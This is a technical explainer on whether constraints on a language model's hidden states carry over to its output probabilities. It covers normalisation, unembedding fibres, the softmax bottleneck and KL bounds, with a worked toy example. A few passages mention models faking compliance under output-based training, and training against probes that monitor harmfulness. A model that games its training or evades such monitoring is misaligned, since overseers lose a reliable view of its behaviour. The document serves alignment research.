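# Whether constraints on hidden representations carry over to output probabilities in language models

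## From hidden states to next-token probabilities

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and adds it to the text. Most current models compute the probabilities with a transformer, a neural network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text and revises that list layer by layer. The list at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The network turns a hidden state into probabilities only after the last layer.

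Researchers can read a good deal from a model's hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. They also change these states by adding vectors, deleting information, or training the model until its hidden states meet some condition. They usually care about the text the model produces, and hope that changing the hidden states will change the output probabilities as intended. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, describe the assumption behind much of this work, which is that anyone who can locate a concept in the hidden states can act on it there and get the intended change in the output. They add that this assumption often fails. Whether it holds depends on the condition, the layer, and which feature of the probabilities is examined.

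### The forward pass

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and these vectors are the starting hidden states. Each layer then adds two more vectors at every position. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer k does this:

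hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + fₖ

The term aₖ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other positions. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula. An attention head multiplies the current position's state by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the state of every position it can attend to by another matrix to get "keys". It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and turns them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and a last matrix maps the average back to the size of the hidden state. The term fₖ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and takes as input the state after attention has added its part.

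The running sum is called the "residual stream", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the whole path from embedding to sampled token in these terms. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 20, it stays in the sum, but every later layer computes with the altered state and may add something that amplifies or cancels the change.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with public weights, has 61 layers, hidden states of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (DeepSeek, 2026). It departs from the plain sum of an ordinary transformer by carrying four parallel streams instead of one. Each layer reads a mixture of the streams and writes back into all four, and a small matrix mixes them between layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another departure, in which a layer combines the outputs of earlier layers using learned weights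 instead of adding them equally. In such models, a change at a middle layer reaches the output by a different route than in an ordinary transformer, but the output step still needs only one final vector.

That step begins with final normalisation, which rescales the final hidden state h. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean m of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g and adds a learned offset o:

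z = g ⊙ (h − m) / σ + o

The sign ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction was dispensable and proposed RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate:

z = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

Some differences between final hidden states never affect the output probabilities because normalization removes them. For example, with all gains at 1 and no offset, LayerNorm maps the state (6, 2, 2, 2) to (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), and RMSNorm maps it to (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Doubling the state to (12, 4, 4, 4) changes neither result. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the original state changes the RMSNorm result but not the LayerNorm result.

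Transformers also normalise inside their layers, and the placement affects how large hidden states get. Most models normalise the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network. Some, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalise the outputs. Kan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the final hidden states. This limit grows exponentially with depth in models that normalise only the inputs and are trained with the usual penalty on large weights, but only linearly in models that normalise both inputs and outputs. A change of length 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the hidden state it changes.

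The normalised state z then meets the unembedding, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Token i's row is its unembedding vector wᵢ, and the dot product of that row with z is the token's logit, or score:

ℓᵢ = wᵢ · z

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro this matrix holds around 900 million numbers. Some models learn it separately and others reuse the embedding table, as *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes. Softmax finally turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

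pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Papers often shorten all this to softmax(Wh), without showing the normalisation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) does this, and its "hidden state" is the vector z here. The distinction between z and h matters because the logits are linear in z but not in h, which normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on h.

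### A model with three tokens

A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a normalised state with two coordinates, z = (x, y), is small enough to calculate by hand. It omits the layers and the normalisation and lets z be any point in the plane, whereas a real normalised state always lies on a fixed ellipsoid. The calculation for the state (1, 0) is as follows.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
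|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.499 |
| B | (2, −0.5) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.499 |
| C | (−4, 0) | −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

For a hidden state (x, y), the logits of A, B and C are 2x + 0.5y, 2x − 0.5y and −4x. The x coordinate mostly determines how probable C is relative to A and B, and y determines how probable A is relative to B.

### Ways of measuring the output

The log-odds of two tokens are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Softmax divides both by the same total, so the total cancels:

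log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z

Nazir and colleagues build their method on this linearity. In the toy model, the log-odds of A against B are y, and those of A against C are 6x + 0.5y. At (1, 0) these are 0 and 6, so A is as likely as B and about 400 times as likely as C.

Researchers are often interested in the total probability of a set of tokens, called an event probability. Shafran and Geva use it to measure how strongly an output expresses a concept. For refusal, they would add up the probabilities of tokens such as "cannot" and "won't". If A and B were those two tokens, the toy model at (1, 0) would have a refusal probability of about 0.999. Event probabilities lack the simple form of log-odds between single tokens. The log-odds of "A or B" against C are 6x + log(exp(y/2) + exp(−y/2)), which is not linear in the state. Researchers also have to choose which tokens to include.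 Shafran and Geva include a token if it occurs in texts written to show the concept but never in the neutral ones. An event probability covers only one position, but a refusal may take a whole sentence to express, so they also define a version that adds up the changes over several later positions.

For the output as a whole there is the KL divergence of one distribution p from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

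The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are equal, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.51 in one order and 0.37 in the other (with natural logarithms). Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that KL divergence gives the right notion of distance between the vectors that enter softmax. Under this notion, two vectors are close if they produce similar outputs, regardless of the straight-line distance between them.

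### Reading, steering and training hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. The usual kind is linear. It has a weight vector β and an offset b, and its score is

q(h) = β · h + b

The probe predicts that the property is present when its score q is positive, and 1 / (1 + exp(−q)) gives its estimated probability. Training fits the probe's weights to labelled examples without using the unembedding, so a probe can classify accurately even if its direction has little relation to any token's logit.

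Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of some vector v:

h′ = h + αv

The vector may be a probe's β or the difference between the average hidden state on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it.

A training penalty works on the weights of the model instead. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the general form as

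total loss = task loss + λ × violation

where the violation measures, from internal representations, how far the model is from meeting the condition and λ sets the price. They note that at a finite price training need not enforce the condition. A one-number example shows why. Let the task loss be (u − 1)² and the violation u². The total is lowest at u = 1/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 training settles on 0.1, and no finite λ brings it to zero. Training has a further complication that steering lacks: unless someone freezes the later layers and the unembedding, they change as well, and the same hidden state may come to mean something else for the output.

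When the goal is good output, the main reason to constrain hidden states is that output examples leave too much open. A model that screens job applications can score every training example correctly while relying on the applicant's gender, and Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives no reason to prefer one feature over another that lowers the loss equally well. A constraint on the representations can specify what the examples do not. It may also improve generalisation. Training on outputs rewards answers that look right on the training prompts, and a capable model may learn to produce such answers without acquiring the intended behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests that such superficial compliance could be harder when the objective applies to internals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training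 Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe the contrast informally as teaching a model what to "think" rather than what to "say". Both reasons assume that the constraint on hidden states governs the output.

### Constraints and transfer

A constraint is a condition on hidden states, whether imposed exactly or only as a penalty. The strictest constraint fixes a whole state. Irpan and colleagues do this with activation patching. They record the hidden states on a plain prompt, then run the model on the same request with a misleading addition and replace the states at matching positions with the recorded ones. Patching the final hidden state at one position determines every next-token probability there. Patching a middle layer at that position doesn't fully determine them, because attention in later layers can still bring in information from unpatched positions.

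A much weaker constraint fixes the value of a single linear function of the state, β · h = c. In a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hidden size, this leaves 7,167 of 7,168 directions free. Park and colleagues treat steering as the task of reaching a target value of β · h while changing everything else as little as possible.

A constraint can also keep a hidden state h near a reference state r, either by requiring ‖h − r‖ ≤ ε or by penalising the squared distance between them. Irpan and colleagues' training method uses a penalty. The reference is the original model's hidden state on the plain prompt, and the penalty averages the squared distance over all layers and over the tokens shared at the end of both prompts.

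*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains a model to lower the score q(h) that a probe assigns to a hidden state h, where a positive score signals harmfulness or dishonesty. With a single probe, the loss at each token is max(0, 1 + q(h)). This is zero for any score of −1 or lower, so the loss does not distinguish between hidden states in that range. The method also adds a KL term that keeps the output probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's, so it constrains both hidden states and outputs.

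A constraint on the hidden states at certain layers and positions can transfer to an output quantity, such as a log-odds, an event probability or a KL divergence, in three different senses. Satisfying the constraint may fix the quantity, bound it or reliably move it.

A single constraint can transfer to one output quantity and not at all to another. A constraint fixes a quantity if it leaves only one possible value, and bounds it if it keeps the quantity within a stated range. In the toy model, setting y = 0 fixes the log-odds of A against B at zero, but the probability of "A or B" can still be nearly anything between 0 and 1, depending on x. Setting x = 1 bounds the probability of C at or below 0.0013 for every value of y, but the probability of A can still approach 0 or 1.

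An intervention moves a quantity reliably if it shifts that quantity in the intended direction across a stated range of starting states. In the toy model, a line of calculus proves that raising y raises the probability of A from every state, although the rise is tiny where C already has nearly all the probability. In a real transformer, with dozens of layers between the intervention and the logits, a claim of reliability usually rests on experiments, which support it only for the prompts, layers and sizes of change that someone has tested.

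## In what sense the output projection is many-to-one

A common argument for doubting that constraints on hidden states transfer to probabilities goes like this:

1. The output step is many-to-one, so many hidden states give the same output.
2. A model can therefore satisfy a constraint on its hidden states by moving within a fibre, which is the set of all hidden states that give the same value of some output quantity.
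3. So satisfying the constraint need not change the output.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a version of this argument about steering. It approximates the effect of adding a small vector at a middle layer with a matrix, the Jacobian, which maps the added vector to a change in the logits. If the matrix sends some vector to zero, adding that vector to a steering vector leaves the logits the same, so experiments on outputs cannot distinguish the two steering vectors. But the matrix has one row per token and one column per coordinate of the hidden state, so when there are more tokens than coordinates, it may send only the zero vector to zero. The paper's bound on the rank does not rule this out, so the paper relies on measurements. It counts only directions whose singular value exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest, and finds 57 in a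 Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model. The remaining directions have a weak effect on the logits rather than no effect.

How many hidden states the output step maps to the same output depends on what counts as the output. Almost no two hidden states give the same full next-token distribution, but a great many give the same refusal probability or most likely token.

### The full distribution

GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps a normalised state of 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. It gives two states the same logits only if their difference is in its null space, the set of vectors it maps to zero. If the matrix's 768 columns are linearly independent, the null space contains only the zero vector, so different normalised states get different logits. The columns of such a tall matrix are normally independent. In a random matrix they are independent with probability 1, and in a trained one they would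 be dependent only through an exact coincidence among the weights.

Softmax does merge some sets of logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Two normalised states z and z′ therefore give the same distribution exactly when their logits differ by a shared shift, which means that

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · (z − z′) = 0 for every pair of tokens i and j

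The hidden size d is the number of coordinates in a hidden state. If the differences between unembedding vectors span all d dimensions, only z = z′ satisfies this condition. Again, the differences would fail to span all d dimensions only by coincidence.

In the toy model, we can work out the state from the probabilities. The log-odds of A against B equal y, and those of A against C equal 6x + 0.5y. If the first are 0 and the second are 6, the state must be (1, 0).

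Nazir and colleagues prove the general version. Take any d + 1 tokens, choose one as a reference, and compute log(pᵢ / p_ref) for each of the others. These d numbers are a linear function of the normalised state:

r = Az, where the rows of A are the differences wᵢ − w_ref

If A is invertible, z = A⁻¹r, so r contains the same information as z. Someone who doesn't know the unembedding can still compute r, but it gives them z in unknown coordinates. A poor choice of tokens can make A lose rank, and in practice the method worked better with d + 100 random tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary. To test the compression, Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct hidden prompts from r and compared it with an earlier network that reads the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary. With a single generation step from Llama 2 Chat, the network using r recovered 24.3% of prompts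 exactly, compared with 17.0% for the earlier network.

Knowing the model's weights makes it possible to invert the output probabilities back to the output of normalisation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) subtract the mean from the log-probabilities, which gives the logits up to a shared shift. They then apply a pseudoinverse of the unembedding and undo the learned gain and offset. The result should lie on a sphere, because normalisation puts every state there. In tests on probabilities from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, the recovered vectors lay several orders of magnitude closer to the sphere with the weights of the model that had produced the probabilities than with another model's weights.

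Normalisation itself maps different final hidden states to the same output. RMSNorm removes length, so the fibre of the full distribution is the ray of all positive multiples of h. LayerNorm also removes the mean, so in GPT-2 the fibre consists of all states a·h + b·(1, 1, …, 1) with a > 0, which span two of the 768 dimensions. Length is not removed exactly, because implementations add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so a shorter hidden state comes out slightly shorter after normalisation.

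All this assumes exact arithmetic. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes how the unembedding amplifies some directions much less than others. Because computers round, the recovery can be less accurate in those directions.

### Different prompts and the same distribution

A separate set of theorems concerns prompts. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer, almost surely, no two different prompts end in the same final hidden state, even though attention, normalisation and activation functions can all merge vectors.

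Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states at the last token as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside the volume-zero set with probability 1, if they are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. A finite vocabulary and context window allow only finitely many prompts,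 so all of them get distinct states with probability 1.

The theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It also excludes hand-made weights, because someone could give two tokens identical embeddings, and swapping one for the other would then change nothing. For real models, which use finite precision, the evidence is empirical. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two last-token states within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

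Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the theorem from hidden states to next-token distributions. The same proof works if some setting of the weights gives the two prompts different distributions. They construct such a setting by choosing unembedding vectors so that each prompt has a different most likely token. Two different prompts therefore almost surely give different distributions, even though the output step maps some distinct final hidden states to the same distribution.

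These theorems have little bearing on interventions, because prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space and steering usually moves a state off that set. The linear result above is more useful for interventions on the final hidden state h. Adding a vector v changes the distribution unless v only rescales h or, with LayerNorm, also shifts all its coordinates equally. Neither the theorems nor the linear result gives the size of the change, and two distributions count as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place.

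### Events, top tokens and text

Researchers who want a model to refuse harmful requests rarely care about all 50,257 probabilities. They may care about the probability of a single event, and a very large set of hidden states gives the same value for it. Fixing one number generically reduces a d-dimensional space to d − 1 dimensions. ("Generically" excludes exceptional values, such as a maximum that only one state reaches.) In GPT-2, the fibre of an event probability, meaning the set of hidden states that share it, therefore has 767 dimensions. Two of these correspond to the hidden state's length and mean, which don't affect the distribution. Moving along the other 765 changes the distribution only by redistributing probability among tokens inside the event or among tokens outside it.

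In the toy model, suppose again that A and B are the refusal tokens. The states (1, 0) and (0.779, 4) both give a refusal probability of about 0.999. A and B are equally likely at (1, 0), but at (0.779, 4) A has probability 0.981 and B has 0.018.

Multiple-choice tests are another example of a coarse output. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) considers questions with four answer tokens. A small change to the hidden state affects the answers' logits only through its component in the span of four vectors, one per answer. This span has at most four dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095 in the models concerned, so even a large change to the hidden state may leave the choice of answer nearly unchanged. It can still change the answers' probabilities, because the softmax total includes every other token in the vocabulary, but the answers' log-odds against one another stay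 fixed.

The set of hidden states that share a top token has the full dimension of the space. Token i is the top token wherever (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z > 0 for every other token j. In the toy model, A is the top token wherever y > 0 and 6x + 0.5y > 0, which is a wedge of the plane. From any point inside the wedge, a small enough step in any direction leaves A as the top token.

Small changes to the hidden state in any direction can also leave the ranking of the whole vocabulary unchanged, but the regions of hidden states that share a full ranking are much narrower. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, show that full rankings contain enough information for an outsider to approximate the unembedding without seeing any probabilities. They also took 100 rankings from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and updated its weights once. None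 of the full rankings was still possible under the new unembedding.

The table lists the dimension of each fibre in GPT-2's final hidden state, assuming generic weights and exact arithmetic.

| Output quantity held fixed | Dimension of the fibre (out of 768) |
|---|---|
| Full next-token distribution | 2 |
| Log-odds among four answer tokens | 765 |
| Log-odds of two tokens | 767 |
| Probability of one event | 767 |
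| Ranking of all tokens | 768 |
| Top token | 768 |

Sampled text distinguishes even fewer hidden states than the probabilities do. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any hidden state could have produced any sampled token. Repeated sampling from the same state gradually reveals the probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely token, however, the text shows only which token ranks first at each position, not the probabilities. With top-k sampling, the software keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. As long as the list of tokens stays the same, the rescaled probabilities depend only on k − 1 log-odds. For k = 20 in GPT-2, that leaves 749 dimensions in which the state can vary without changing them.

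### When a constraint fixes an output quantity

A constraint on hidden states fixes an output quantity exactly when all the states it allows lie in one fibre of that quantity, meaning that they all give it the same value. Having large fibres therefore does not alone determine whether a constraint transfers.

Fixing the whole normalised state leaves one allowed state and so fixes every output quantity at that position. A single linear constraint β · z = c fixes much less. To find out whether it fixes the log-odds of tokens i and j, split the difference of their unembedding vectors into a part along β and a part r perpendicular to it:

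wᵢ − wⱼ = kβ + r

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z = kc + r · z

The constraint fixes kc but not r · z, so it fixes the log-odds only if r = 0, which means that β is parallel to wᵢ − wⱼ. Several linear constraints together fix the log-odds only if some weighted sum of their vectors equals wᵢ − wⱼ. A probe's weight vector would satisfy this condition only by accident.

Real normalised states lie on an ellipsoid, which creates an exception. If c is the largest value that β · z can take there, only one state satisfies the constraint, so c fixes the full distribution. Most constraints in practice are far from that extreme.

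Fixing a log-odds fixes neither of the two probabilities. In the toy model, y = 0 makes A and B equally likely, but each has probability 0.499 at x = 1, one third at x = 0 and 0.002 at x = −1. No other linear constraint would do better. The reciprocal of A's probability is a sum of exponentials over all tokens:

1 / p_A = Σⱼ exp((wⱼ − w_A) · z)

As z moves along a straight line, each exponent changes at a constant rate. A sum of such exponentials stays constant only if every rate is zero, in which case the full distribution stays constant too. We have seen that this does not happen for generic unembeddings, so the fibre of a single token's probability contains no straight lines. A linear constraint that leaves even one line of states free therefore cannot fix that probability. This argument holds only if z ranges over the whole space, as in the toy model. On an ellipsoid, some symmetrical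 arrangement of unembedding vectors might keep a probability constant, but there is no reason to expect one in a trained model.

Constraints on the final hidden state h are weaker than those on z, because normalisation comes in between. With RMSNorm,

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (g ⊙ (wᵢ − wⱼ)) · h / RMS(h)

Suppose a constraint fixes the numerator at c. If c is zero, tokens i and j are equally likely. If c is positive, token i is more likely, by an amount that depends on the length of h.

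Here the argument at the start of this section can be exactly right. Suppose that β · h is 2 and a constraint requires it to be 10. In a model with RMSNorm, multiplying h by 5 satisfies the constraint without changing any probability (apart from the effect of ε). Multiplying by a positive number cannot change the sign of β · h, but LayerNorm removes this limit. Adding a number t to every coordinate of h changes β · h by t times the sum of β's coordinates and has no effect on the output, so any target can be reached unless that sum is zero. If a researcher constrains z instead, each fibre of the full distribution contains only one state, so any move that satisfies a previously unmet constraint must change some probability.

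A constraint on the hidden state need not change the probability that the researcher cares about. Suppose the toy model is at (1, 0) and a constraint requires y = 4. Moving to (0.779, 4) satisfies the constraint and leaves the refusal probability unchanged. Adding 4 to y instead leads to (1, 4), which also satisfies the constraint, but the probability of C falls from 0.0012 to 0.0003 and the refusal probability rises accordingly. A fibre shows which outcomes are possible, but where the state ends up depends on how the researcher or the training procedure enforces the constraint.

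### The softmax bottleneck

Some output distributions also cannot be produced by any hidden state. A distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has 50,256 free numbers, but a normalised state has at most 768 with which to set them. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) calls this limit the "softmax bottleneck". The paper arranges the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities in a matrix with one row for each context. If the hidden dimension d is smaller than the rank of this matrix minus one, the model cannot produce the true distribution for at least one context, whatever its weights. The paper hypothesises that this matrix has a high rank for natural language, which would make the limit matter in practice.

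*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives a simple example with the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose unembedding vectors tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, then w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. The logits obey the same equation in every context, and exponentiating gives

p_king × p_woman = p_queen × p_man

No hidden state can then give "king" and "woman" a probability of 49% each and "queen" and "man" 1% each, so training towards that distribution cannot reach it by changing the hidden states alone. The toy model does not have this problem, because its two coordinates are enough to set the two free numbers in a distribution over three tokens.

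*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves that a token can never be more probable than every other token if its unembedding vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them. Such a vector is a weighted average of other unembedding vectors, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest. Suppose the toy model had a fourth token at (0, 0). Its logit would always be 0, and the other three logits always add up to 0, so at least one of them would be as high. The fourth token's probability could never exceed one quarter. Demeter and colleagues found the effect in small recurrent models, an older design than the transformer. In one with 200-dimensional states, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities in the training text had peaks averaging 0.1%, compared with 99% for the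 top 500 words outside the interior.

The problem shrinks as the dimension grows, because random points in high dimensions are likely all to be corners of their convex hull, even when there are many more points than dimensions. Recent results suggest that the bottleneck matters little for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to make any chosen token the most likely one and to give it the correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. If the unembedding vectors are spaced around a circle, pointing the state at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the state raises its probability towards 1. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities*, show that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities to all of the m most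 likely tokens at once, for fairly large m. They also prove an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained unembedding can specify.

The limit is much tighter for complete rankings. Finlayson and colleagues report that a random unembedding with 7 tokens and 3 dimensions can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, and that this share shrinks rapidly as the numbers of tokens and dimensions grow. The bottleneck therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens, which could still matter to someone who wants to keep many rare harmful tokens at specific low probabilities.

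These limits apply to one position, where a single vector determines all the logits. Later tokens depend on new hidden states, so the unembedding does not force a similar limit on longer text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) nevertheless finds that a similar limit holds approximately. The paper builds a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of continuation and next token, and finds that a low-rank matrix approximates it well.

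### Gradients through the unembedding

The unembedding is many-to-one in the backward pass. Backpropagation first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, then multiplies it by the transpose of W to get the gradient for the normalised state. In GPT-2, the transpose maps 50,257 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 49,489 dimensions. Gradients from an objective on the probabilities reach the earlier layers only through this step, whereas gradients from an objective on the hidden states don't pass through it.

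Godey and Artzi found that the null space contained 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. They argue that losing this much of the gradient makes training much less efficient. To test this, they trained eight models with the same transformer layers, about 2 billion parameters in total, and limited the rank of the unembedding to values between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed about a sixteenth as many training tokens to match the final loss of the one with rank 32. They also trained models on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Transformers can in principle represent this language perfectly, but the models failed to learn it with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

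Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts Godey and Artzi's measurement but disputes their conclusion. A hidden state with d coordinates can only move in d directions, so much of the gradient describes changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce. The part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden state still updates the unembedding, and removing it from that update raised the loss by 0.63 in a small model. Lowering the rank of the unembedding restricts both the gradient that reaches the hidden state and the distributions the model can produce, so Godey and Artzi's comparison mixes the two effects.

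Murugan separated the two effects by keeping the ordinary unembedding for predictions and reducing the rank only of the gradient sent back. In a model with 96-dimensional states, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the unembedding itself raised it by 0.180. The repeated-token result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the models with the largest vocabulary saw only about five independent texts per token. These experiments used models with at most 2.3 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's, so the balance between the two effects could be different at scale. But they show that the missing 95% to 99% is a poor measure of how much learning is lost.

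## How far a small change in the final hidden state can move probabilities

Many constraints only keep a hidden state near a reference, such as the original model's state on the same text. When the constrained state is the final one, we can calculate how much the probabilities can still change, because only normalisation, one matrix multiplication and softmax come after it. Two changes of the same length but in different directions can have very different effects on the output, and the one that moves the logits less may move the probabilities more.

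### A bound that holds in every direction

Suppose the normalised state moves from z to z′, a distance of at most e. The log-odds of token i against token j change by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (z′ − z), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the tokens' unembedding vectors. A dot product never exceeds the product of the lengths of its two vectors, so this change is at most e times the distance between wᵢ and wⱼ.

For a single probability, recall that 1 / pᵢ is the sum of exp((wⱼ − wᵢ) · z) over all tokens j. Let Rᵢ be the largest distance between token i's unembedding vector and any other token's. The move changes each exponent by at most eRᵢ, so each term in the sum grows or shrinks by a factor of at most exp(eRᵢ). The same limit then applies to the whole sum, which gives

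|log pᵢ(z′) − log pᵢ(z)| ≤ eRᵢ

If the normalised state stays within distance e of a reference state, and R is the largest distance between any two unembedding vectors, each token's probability can change by a factor of at most exp(eR). The same limit applies to the probability of an event, because that is the sum of the probabilities of its tokens. The KL divergence is an average of changes in log-probability, so it is at most eR.

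The guarantee is loose in the toy model. The token farthest from A is C, at a distance of √(6² + 0.5²) ≈ 6.02, so a move of length 1 can change A's probability by a factor of at most exp(6.02), or about 412. Starting from (1, 0), this bound would allow A's probability to fall from 0.499 to 0.0012, but the lowest it can actually reach after a move of length 1 is about 0.269, near (1, −1), a decrease by a factor of 1.9.

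No smaller bound would hold for every starting state. At (−3, 0), C has nearly all the probability, and a move of length 1 in the direction from C's vector to A's multiplies A's tiny probability by about 412. The local sensitivity of log pᵢ is the distance from wᵢ to the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors. At (1, 0), that average lies almost midway between A and B, so the sensitivity for A is only 0.5. The bound instead uses the distance from wᵢ to the farthest token's vector, however improbable that token is.

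A constraint on the final hidden state h gives a similar guarantee once we account for normalisation. If h stays within a distance s of a reference r, then under RMSNorm the normalised state moves by at most

s × (largest gain) / (average of RMS(h) and RMS(r))

The same limit on s therefore gives a tighter guarantee when the hidden states are large. With gains of 1, a change of length 1 moves the normalised state by at most 0.1 if both states have a root mean square of 10, and by at most 1 if both have a root mean square of 1. A training penalty on the distance guarantees less than a hard limit, because it lowers the average distance but can leave a few states far from their references.

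### KL divergence for small changes

A more precise estimate needs the current probabilities. Let δᵢ be the change in token i's logit. Softmax gives the new probabilities as pᵢ exp(δᵢ), divided by their total, and substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

KL(p ‖ p′) = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

For small changes, the first-order terms cancel, and the leading term that remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

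KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(δᵢ − m)², where m = Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ

Halving a small change in the final hidden state divides the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions by about four. The same rule holds at earlier layers, but there the map from hidden state to logits includes all the remaining layers.

Many methods use a simpler measure, the squared logit distance D. This is the sum of the squared logit changes after subtracting their plain average, which softmax ignores. Xu, in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, writes both measures as sums over pairs of tokens. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

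D = (1/V) Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

2 KL ≈ Σ pᵢpⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)²

where both sums run over all pairs. Each squared term is the squared change in the log-odds of two tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, and nearly all of them include a token with almost no chance of coming next. The logit distance counts all pairs equally, whereas KL divergence depends almost entirely on the pairs of plausible tokens.

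Here are two moves of length 1 from (1, 0) in the toy model:

| New state | Squared logit distance | Half the variance | Exact KL | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 24 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.499 to 0.500 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.499 to 0.730 |

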